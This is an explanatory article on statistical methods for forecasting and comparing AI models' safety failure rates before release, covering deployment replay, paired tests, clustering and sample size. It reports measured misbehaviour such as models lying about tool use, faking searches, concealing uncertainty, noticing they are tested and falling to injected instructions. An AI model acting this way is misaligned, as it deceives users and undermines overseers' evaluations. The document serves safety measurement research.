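Replay's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of change. The appendix to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports 13 cases, pooled over three releases, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties, in which neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers about extremism.

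In five of the 13 cases, only one of the two methods got the direction right, and each time it was replay. If both methods were equally likely to be the right one in each of these cases, the same method would be right in all five about one time in 16. The evidence favours replay, but less strongly than the two percentages suggest.

Of the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9. A developer cannot tell at forecast time which group a case belongs to, because the grouping depends on the real rates after release.

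Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table gives GPT-5.4 forecasts for six kinds of misbehaviour, along with the previous model's rates. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for the answer.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
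| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but it underpredicted calculator hacking 21-fold. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 85% below GPT-5.2's actual rate, while the true rate more than tripled.

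OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold over all the releases. For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well as assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. By the published rates, both methods had a median error of about 1.5-fold over the 20 kinds.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the previous rates, and the data did not support it. They scored each forecast q against K flagged answers among N with the log loss,

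−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N

which is lower for forecasts that make the observed count less surprising. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. To obtain a p-value, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in loss in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured replay at least as much as the real one did. The result was 0.66.

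A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate that average. Replay would do better than the previous rates if invented facts were excluded, and would fall much further behind them if lying about tools were excluded. The result therefore gives little information about how well replay forecasts rarer harms.

The researchers also registered the hypothesis that replay would forecast real rates better than estimates from Challenging Prompts. To make those estimates, they used the three earlier models to fit a straight line between the logarithms of the test result and the real rate for each of nine kinds of disallowed content, then used the line to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Replay had the lower loss for six of the nine, with a p-value of 0.047.

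That p-value is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts and entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The corrections raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047 for this second comparison and from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with previous rates. Both changes made replay look worse. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports each stage and states that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

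### Errors from the replay environment and from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs technically from the real product, or because people start different conversations after the release. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying it on its own real conversations. Write R(old) for its failure rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes, R(new) for its rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes, and A for its actual rate. Then

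R(old) / A = [R(old) / R(new)] × [R(new) / A]

The first factor on the right is the error from changed prefixes, since both of its rates use the same model and replay environment. The second is the error from the environment, since both of its rates use the same model and traffic. The two errors can offset each other, for example if one factor is 2 and the other is 0.5.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. Flaws in the environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from that used for real traffic, which they say they have since fixed.

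Changes in the prefixes mattered less, but their effect was not negligible. Failure rates typically varied more between weeks of a single deployment than from one deployment to the next, although changes to system prompts during a deployment may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had drawn their prefixes from a long period of past traffic and concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

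An environment error matters less when both versions go through the same replay, provided it changes both versions' rates by the same factor. OpenAI used this design for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a 53% reduction. If the two sets of flags were independent, the ratio formula from the previous section would give a 95% interval of 30% to 69% for the reduction.

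The models still sometimes recognized during replay that they were being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model showed it, the reduction was about 57%. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, but this check cannot detect unwritten awareness.

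### What replay leaves out

Replay leaves out how users would respond to the new reply, and it keeps the old model's earlier replies in the prefix. If a mitigation makes a model refuse at the start of a harmful conversation, users would never have sent many of the later recorded messages, yet replay still tests the new model on them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. That may not hold for a mitigation that changes conversations more than the releases in that study did.

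The files, programs and services that a coding agent uses may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only connections to services.

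To check realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. OpenAI reports a rate of 42.6% in the later replay for Astra, which used a newer judge.

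OpenAI reports that in these experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers still need difficult prompts and deliberate attacks to find such failures. For future work, the researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the unequal sampling.

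### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot normally obtain a company's private conversations, so OpenAI also tested replay on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. OpenAI had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, OpenAI could also identify which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

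In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but an error of that size could easily mask the effect of a mitigation that halves a failure rate.

The old conversations revealed a failure specific to a new model, calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 produced at a rate similar to that in real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to using tools and carrying out long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they gave few opportunities for such behaviour.

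Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either, which a judge may need to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside audit of a mitigation against concealed uncertainty would therefore be much less reliable than the average suggests.

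## Running both versions on the same prompts

A developer can send the same prompts to both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. This *paired comparison* usually gives a narrower confidence interval than comparing the two overall failure rates, and it needs no extra answers, only a record of how each version did on each prompt. It does not correct for badly chosen prompts or a biased judge.

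### From answers to differences

The standard analysis has four steps:

1. Run both versions on every prompt and have the same judge score each answer, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer.
2. Where a version answered a prompt several times, average its scores for that prompt.
3. For each prompt, subtract the old version's score from the new version's.
4. Calculate the mean of these differences and its standard error.

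If the old version failed in three of five answers to a prompt and the new version failed in one of five, their scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and the difference is −0.4.

Averaging the answers to each prompt keeps the prompt as the unit of analysis, so repeated answers do not count as independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further and groups each prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them into one cluster, which reduced 195 rows of data to 75 clusters in one measurement.

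Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers to each question. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. At temperature one, a single answer has a variance of 1/4, and averaging can remove up to 1/6, leaving 1/12. At temperature zero, each chance rounds to 0 or 1, so the variance is still 1/4 but averaging can't reduce it.

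The rest of this analysis uses a test of 400 prompts with one answer from each version:

| | New version fails | New version is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Old version is safe | 12 | 308 | 320 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The failure rate falls from 20% to 13%, a change of −7.0 points. Miller's unpaired formula is the one already used for separately drawn prompts, √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²). It gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from −12.1 to −1.9. The paired formula uses the difference dᵢ on each prompt and the mean difference d̄:

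SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Here 40 differences are −1, 12 are +1 and 348 are zero. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the interval runs from −10.5 to −3.5.

Checking whether the separate intervals around each rate overlap is a common shortcut, but it can miss a statistically significant change. In this example, the old version's interval is 16.1% to 23.9% and the new version's is 9.7% to 16.3%. They overlap even though the change is almost four standard errors from zero.

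### Why the covariance term helps

The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The covariance is positive when the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. In the example, 10% of prompts fail under both versions, but only 20% × 13% = 2.6% would if the failures were unrelated. The covariance is the difference between these figures, 0.074, so the variance is 0.113 + 0.160 − 0.148 = 0.125. That is 54% less than without the covariance term, and an unpaired test would need about 2.2 times as many prompts per version to be as precise.

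Gains of this size occur in real data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons between open models on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. In the median comparison, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test to detect the same gap.

Pairing cancels the difficulty a prompt poses for both versions, but not the randomness in their answers, because the chance errors of the two versions are independent. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces that randomness, so the two methods work best together. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the gap in scores needed for a p-value below 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when typical models solve about half of them. The required gap was 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both. Wang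 studied only tests that score whether answers are correct, so the gains on safety tests may differ.

The covariance can also be negative if a mitigation fixes one group of weak prompts but creates a similar weakness in another, because each version then does well where the other does badly. The paired standard error will then be larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use.

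### McNemar's test

When each score is 0 or 1, only the prompts on which the versions disagree show which version did better. Let b be the number that failed only before the mitigation and c the number that fail only after it. If the mitigation made no difference, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group, so b − c would have a mean of zero and a variance of b + c. McNemar's test squares the observed difference and divides it by this variance:

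(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 12)² / 52 = 784 / 52 = 15.1

A value above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05, and 15.1 gives about 0.0001. The unpaired comparison of the same data gives a p-value of 0.007.

An exact calculation is safer when the two versions disagree on only a few prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to one when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The choice of test matters less with larger samples. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 prompts, five paired tests all had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%.

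A report should give b and c as well as the p-value. A mitigation that fixed 28 prompts and caused no new failures would produce the same change of −7.0 points as one that fixed 40 and caused 12, but a developer would want to investigate the 12 new failures. Some of these may reflect only random variation in answers. Running the old version twice shows how many prompts change outcome without any mitigation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test on two samples from the same model.

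### Prompts that come in families

Both the paired formula and McNemar's test assume that different prompts give independent differences. If the prompts come in families, such as paraphrases of one request, Miller's clustered formula replaces the paired one. An equivalent way to write it is

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √( Σ over families of [ Σ within the family of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

The calculation adds up the deviations in each family before squaring. If a mitigation works on all four paraphrases of a request or on none, their deviations have the same sign and the squared sum is large. If the four results are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the squared sum is smaller.

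Suppose the 400 prompts consist of 100 families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between the differences within a family. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.5, from 1.8 to 2.8 points, and the interval becomes −12.5 to −1.5. Dividing McNemar's statistic by the design effect reduces it from 15.1 to 6.0, which raises the p-value to about 0.014. The evidence still favours the mitigation, but a true improvement of only two points is now plausible.

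Miller's ratios of clustered to naive standard errors, which reached 3.05 on DROP (588 passages), are for single scores. When two versions are compared on the same prompts, the ratio depends on how correlated the *differences* in score are within a family of prompts. That correlation can be much lower than the correlation between single scores, because pairing removes difficulty that the whole family has for both versions.

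The design effect can also be high. Kotawala calculated it for nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median was 1.9, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mainly from certain subjects. If we ignore subjects, 432 questions appear to be enough to detect that 6.6-point gap reliably, but even the full test is too small once we account for them.

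### Choosing the level of clustering

Prompts often belong to several groups, such as a paraphrase set, a template and a harm category. A useful rule is to cluster by the largest group that a developer would replace as a whole when building a new test of the same kind. If a new test would use new templates, the template is the cluster, even when each template produced dozens of prompts that look different.

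The rule also means that a developer who cares about exactly six harm categories should not cluster by category. Any new test would keep all six, so they are not a sample. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of coding leaderboards, makes the same distinction for code repositories. It resamples tasks within each repository when the mix of repositories is fixed, and resamples whole repositories when tasks in the same repository share an effect.

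The choice of clusters can change the conclusion. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps when every question counted as independent, and six when questions were clustered by subject. Splitting each subject in half gave five. Grouping questions into four levels of difficulty gave nine, but that grouping is hard to justify because nobody sampled questions by difficulty and Kotawala derived the levels from the models' own results.

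When the right level of analysis is debatable, a developer can report results at more than one. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether models respond consistently when the same safety facts reach them through different interfaces, uses matched pairs of prompts as its main unit. It then repeats the analysis with 43 families of templates as the clusters, and again with each family left out in turn to check whether a single family produced the result.

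Some tests have clusters that cross instead of nesting. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) has 728 test cases, each combining an ordinary task for an AI agent with an attacker's goal. Two cases can share a task, a goal or neither, so clustering by task alone would miss the correlation between cases with the same goal. A standard remedy is to add the variance clustered by task to the variance clustered by goal, then subtract the variance calculated with each case as its own cluster.

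This hardly matters for large effects. Attacks on OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 1.8% of cases during normal work and 34.0% when the agent had first asked for clarification. Even with a design effect of 10, that difference would be more than five standard errors from zero.

### When there are few clusters

The clustered formula uses deviations from the sample mean, which lies closer to the data than the true mean. With G clusters of equal size, its estimate is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance. This is 1% too low with 100 clusters and 20% too low with five. Multiplying the estimate by G/(G − 1) corrects this bias, but the estimate will still vary a lot from sample to sample.

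To allow for that variation, the interval should use a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier of 1.96 then becomes 1.98 with 100 clusters, 2.09 with 20, 2.26 with 10 and 2.78 with 5. In the 400-prompt example, the correction barely changes the interval.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. One analysis covers 1,680 answers but only 20 separate items, so the choice of reference distribution matters. The reported p-values are 0.025 for the effect on harmful answers and 0.050 for the effect on refusals. A t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise them to about 0.037 and 0.065. The study uses this analysis as a check and relies mainly on a rank test of the 20 paired items.

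No method works well with very few clusters. One approach compares the observed result with the results from every possible way of flipping the signs of the clusters' differences. With five clusters there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if the new version did better in all five. Collecting more prompts from the same five sources would not lower this minimum.

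### Resampling whole clusters

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by simulating repetitions of the study from the data. For the example with 100 families, the developer would:

1. Draw 100 families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all four prompts from each drawn family, with both versions' results, as many times as the family was drawn.
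3. Recalculate the change in the failure rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

For a simple difference, the bootstrap gives about the same answer as the clustered formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. It is useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the failure rate in the worst category. It does not fix a shortage of clusters, because resampling five families adds no information, however many times it is done.

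Resampling individual answers is a serious error because it treats members of the same family as independent. In the example, it would give an interval of roughly −10.5 to −3.5 instead of −12.5 to −1.5. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas written by language models, compares the two methods on 1,200 pairs of ideas from 200 shared contexts. Resampling whole contexts widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking stayed the same because the gaps between them were large enough.

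Resampling the two versions separately is a different mistake, which loses the benefit of pairing. In Wang's example, two training runs were tested on 500 software problems, and the unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish them. With the paired bootstrap, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of defences against social engineering, keeps the pairing by using the same draws of its 20 scenario families for both sides of every comparison.

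Some analysts also resample prompts within each drawn family. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the hierarchical bootstrap, as opposed to the cluster bootstrap, which keeps each family intact. The differences between families already reflect chance variation within them, so the extra resampling usually makes the interval too wide. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses such a procedure with only three or four templates at the top level, so it also reports intervals based on individual items and does not rely on either kind of interval alone.

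### EvoSafeHarness: 1,050 pairs from 210 tasks

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a before-and-after test in enough detail to check the assumption of independence. The mitigation is a *harness*, a layer of written policies and code that surrounds an AI agent and can block or change its actions. An automated search produced a separate harness for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three domains (file systems, finance and telecoms).

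Li and colleagues attacked every agent with and without its harness, using 70 tasks per cell that had not been used in the search. The tasks came from a set of simulated workplaces that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTAP)*. In half of the tasks, the user made the harmful request, and in the other half, the attacker hid instructions in material the agent had to read.

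Attacks succeeded in 479 of the 1,050 pairs (45.6%) without a harness and in 105 (10.0%) with one. McNemar's test was significant in 13 of the 15 cells. The exceptions were two cells with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where at most two attacks had succeeded without a harness. Across all cells, 385 attacks succeeded only without a harness and 11 only with one. Li and colleagues report a pooled p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

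That p-value treats the 1,050 pairs as independent, but they come from only 210 distinct attack tasks, 70 per domain, each run on all five models. A task that a harness blocks easily for one model is probably easier to block for the others too.

The published totals are not detailed enough to calculate this correlation, but we can use them to calculate a worst case. If the five models' differences on a task were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 1 = 5. The table compares this worst case with the original analysis and with one that treats each domain as a single observation.

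| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | 95% interval for the change, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's result on each task | 1,050 | −38.6 to −32.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| Task, with perfect correlation between models | 210 | −42.4 to −28.9 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Domain | 3 | −58.2 to −13.1 | 0.02 |

The repeated tasks make the published p-value far too small, but the conclusion that the harnesses blocked many attacks of the kind tested still holds. It holds even if tasks of the same risk type resemble each other. Attack success fell for 43 of the 53 risk types, stayed the same for 10 and rose for none. If the types were independent and the harnesses had no effect, the chance of all 43 changes being in the same direction would be about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

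A claim about new domains is much less certain. Attack success fell by 41 points for file systems and telecoms but by 25 for finance, and results from three domains are weak evidence about a fourth. Even the interval in the last row assumes that the three are a random sample of domains, which they are not.

Li and colleagues could use the results for each task to replace the worst case with a proper estimate. They would resample the 210 tasks, keeping all five models' results on each task together. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how misleading context affects six models, resamples its 489 clusters in this way. It also calculates each model's rate separately before averaging, so its interval describes an average over those six models.

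Li and colleagues note that their tests do not account for randomness in the search for harnesses or in the models' behaviour. The search could matter a great deal, since average attack success ranged from 5.2% to 17.6% in a smaller experiment with one of the five models, where they changed only the AI model that designed the harnesses. Showing that the search method reliably produces good harnesses would require repeating the search and treating each search as a cluster.

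The tests also provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the harness, because Chen and colleagues had optimised the attacks against a different agent. On another benchmark, Li and colleagues let an attacker revise its attempts against one harness, and the success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% after 16 attempts.

Li and colleagues gave a weaker analysis of the companion metric, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. It fell from 83.1% to 79.8%, and they describe the loss in each cell as within sampling noise because the separate intervals with and without a harness overlap. As the 400-prompt example showed, intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. With 30 ordinary tasks in each of 15 cells, even an unpaired interval for the overall change that ignores clustering runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The agents attempted the same ordinary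 tasks under both conditions, so a paired analysis is possible too, but Li and colleagues do not report how many tasks succeeded only with the harness or only without it.

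## Choosing the number of prompts and repeated answers

Before running a paired comparison, a developer has to choose how many prompts to include and how many times each version answers each prompt. Adding prompts reduces both the prompt variance and the answer variance, while repeating answers reduces only the answer variance.

### Two sources of variance in a paired change

With N prompts and K answers per prompt from each version, the variance of the estimated change is

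(D + P/K) / N

D, the prompt variance of the change, is the variance across prompts of the difference between the old and new versions' failure probabilities. P, the answer variance, is the variance of a single answer from the old version plus that of a single answer from the new one, averaged over prompts. A prompt on which the old version fails 60% of the time and the new one 20% contributes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 to that average.

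Suppose D = 0.03, P = 0.10 and N = 400. With one answer per prompt, the standard error is √(0.13/400), or 1.80 percentage points, which is close to that in the previous section's 400-prompt example. Five answers per prompt lower it to 1.12 points. Ten answers lower it only to 1.00 point, and no number of answers can bring it below √(0.03/400), or 0.87 points.

Treating the 2,000 answers from each version as independent would give a standard error of √(0.13/2,000), or 0.81 points. This is too small, because it is below the limit for 400 prompts. It would be correct for 2,000 different prompts with one answer each.

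### The smallest change a test would usually detect

The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change for which a test has a stated probability, called its *power*, of giving a statistically significant result. Power is usually set at 80%.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short of that threshold half the time. For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true change must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations with probability 80%. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for N gives the number of prompts needed to detect a change δ:

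N = 2.8² × (D + P/K) / δ²

| Answers per prompt | Standard error, 400 prompts | Minimum detectable change, 400 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 points | 5.0 points | about 1,130 |
| 5 | 1.12 points | 3.1 points | about 440 |
| Unlimited | 0.87 points | 2.4 points | about 260 |

At 80% power, a test misses one in five changes of exactly this size. If missing a deterioration would have serious consequences, the developer can plan for 90% power (3.24 standard errors) or 95% (3.6).

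Significant estimates from a test that is too small also exaggerate the true effect. With a standard error of 1.8 points, an estimate must exceed 3.5 points to be significant. If the true improvement is 2 points, about one test in five will produce a significant estimate, and each of those estimates will overstate the improvement by at least 75%.

### More prompts or more answers

For the same total number of answers, new prompts always give at least as much precision as repeats. With the values above, 2,000 prompts answered once have a standard error of 0.81 points, against 1.12 for 400 prompts answered five times. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more pair of answers, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

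K = √(c × P/D)

If writing and checking a prompt costs ten times as much as generating and grading a pair of answers, K is about six. When the set of prompts is fixed, Miller advises increasing K until P/K is much smaller than D, after which further answers have little effect.

Repeating every question can waste most of a budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a 30-question pilot. In the pilot, differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the plan used the budget for new questions first, and for rewordings once those ran out. These figures apply to average scores. Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison,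 because much of the difference between questions cancels.

Like paraphrases, new prompts from the same templates help much less. Guang Qiu, in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew tests of 100 mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many variants of a problem. The standard deviation of one model's score across tests was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

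### Estimating D and P from a pilot

A small pilot run can supply both variances. The developer runs each version several times on, say, 100 prompts, and then:

1. calculates the variance of each version's answers to each prompt, dividing by K − 1, adds the two versions' variances and averages the sums over prompts, which gives P;
2. calculates each prompt's average difference between the versions, and the variance V of those differences over prompts;
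3. subtracts the answer noise that remains in V, which gives D = V − P/K.

If five answers per prompt give P = 0.10 and V = 0.05, then D = 0.05 − 0.10/5 = 0.03. Leaving out the subtraction would make repeated answers look less useful than they are. In a test by Wang with five answers per question, this omission made the estimate of D wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Calculating the answer variance within questions gives a more precise estimate than running the whole test five times and measuring the spread of the five overall failure rates. Both methods estimate the same variance, but the second uses only five numbers instead of hundreds of separate answers. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, the variance of the second estimate was about 500 times as large as that of the first.

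The pilot needs the same mix of prompts as the main test, because answer variance can differ greatly between categories. *The Instability of Safety* called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that definition, 89% of its copyright requests were unstable, but none of its 15 self-harm requests were. If the prompts come in families, the pilot should include whole families so that it can also estimate how strongly results within a family are correlated.

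When the new version does not exist yet, results from earlier versions can replace a pilot. Qiu used ten earlier systems' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to predict how much scores would vary if a test drew its tasks from only a few code repositories. For two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Individual systems varied much more, so a developer should recalculate the variances after testing the new version.

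### Which variance is usually larger

Wang measured both variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. The answer variance P of a paired difference was usually larger than its prompt variance D. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to random answers, so P was more than four times D. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to random answers was about six times the one due to the choice of questions, so P was about 36 times D.

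The same prompts are hard for similar models, and pairing cancels that shared difficulty. A lightly retrained model is similar to its predecessor, so five or ten answers per prompt may improve a comparison between them considerably.

Other mitigations can have the opposite pattern. Suppose a filter blocks 28 of 400 prompts, each of which previously failed every time, and each of the other 372 always gives the same result under both versions. Then D is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065 and P is zero, so repeated answers don't make the estimate more precise.

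Wang's analysis covered only tests of whether answers are correct, treated questions as independent even where they came in groups, and left pairs of models with very different scores out of the main plots. The finding is therefore a reason to measure P in a safety test, but it is a poor substitute for that measurement.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

*The Instability of Safety* showed that answers can vary even at temperature zero. When each model answered 876 harmful prompts five times at that setting, all five texts were identical for 73% of the prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the changes between refusal and compliance came from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical texts differently.

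Models from commercial services also give varying results, even at temperature zero, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change how many requests the server processes together.

Miller's true-or-false example in the previous section showed that repeated answers can remove less variance at a lower temperature. Wang found the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total variance was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but prompt variance was the larger part at 0.2 and answer variance was the larger part at 0.8.

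Most importantly, temperature zero can change the failure rate itself. In a second version of Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. The model is wrong a third of the time at temperature one, but only a quarter of the time at temperature zero, because it then always gives its more likely answer. If users receive answers at temperature one, the developer should test at that temperature and average repeated answers.

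### A drift test that measures its own precision

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, Stanford, October 2026) tests whether further training has changed a model's safety-related behaviour. Thirty "self-interest" questions test whether a model declines resources or powers that its task does not require, and 30 "oversight" questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases, and each version of the model answers every paraphrase twice. A third set has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate language model, the classifier, labels each answer as aligned or not.

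Kaplan compared versions on the same paraphrases and computed intervals by resampling whole questions 10,000 times. For self-interest, correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to 3.0.

The first check was a *null test*, which compares a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. For self-interest, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, and 2 of 40 intervals excluded zero, the expected number. For oversight, 1 of 40 intervals excluded zero, and for harmful requests, none did.

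This result shows that the intervals account properly for randomness in the answers. It does not test whether they account for the choice of questions, which was the same in both samples (so D was zero), or for anything else the samples shared. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is another reason to run both versions at the same time on the same server.

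A null test cannot show that a method detects real changes, so Kaplan also created real changes by further training two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training set ranged from 0% to 100%. Kaplan mainly compared each model with a version trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can alter behaviour. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct medical advice. If the original model had been the reference, part of that fall would have been wrongly attributed to the harmful advice.

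Kaplan also found that, in six self-interest comparisons, randomness in the answers accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance, and the classifier's inconsistency with itself for 2% to 16%. This agrees with Wang's finding, and Kaplan's questions are much closer to a safety test. The classifier's share would probably be larger if it included the choice of classifier, since Messing found that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance in one set of safety ratings.

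Collecting more answers per question would not have helped much, even though most of the variation was random variation between answers to the same question, because each version had already answered each question 12 times. Where the design effect was 3.0, the simple formula for clusters implies that unlimited further answers to the same 30 questions would have reduced the standard error by only about 15%. Greater precision than that would have required more questions.

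The minimum detectable change, again 2.8 standard errors, varied widely. These four comparisons, in percentage points, found little or no drift:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training against all-correct | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful training against all-correct | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: all-correct training against unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
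| Llama: all-correct training against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

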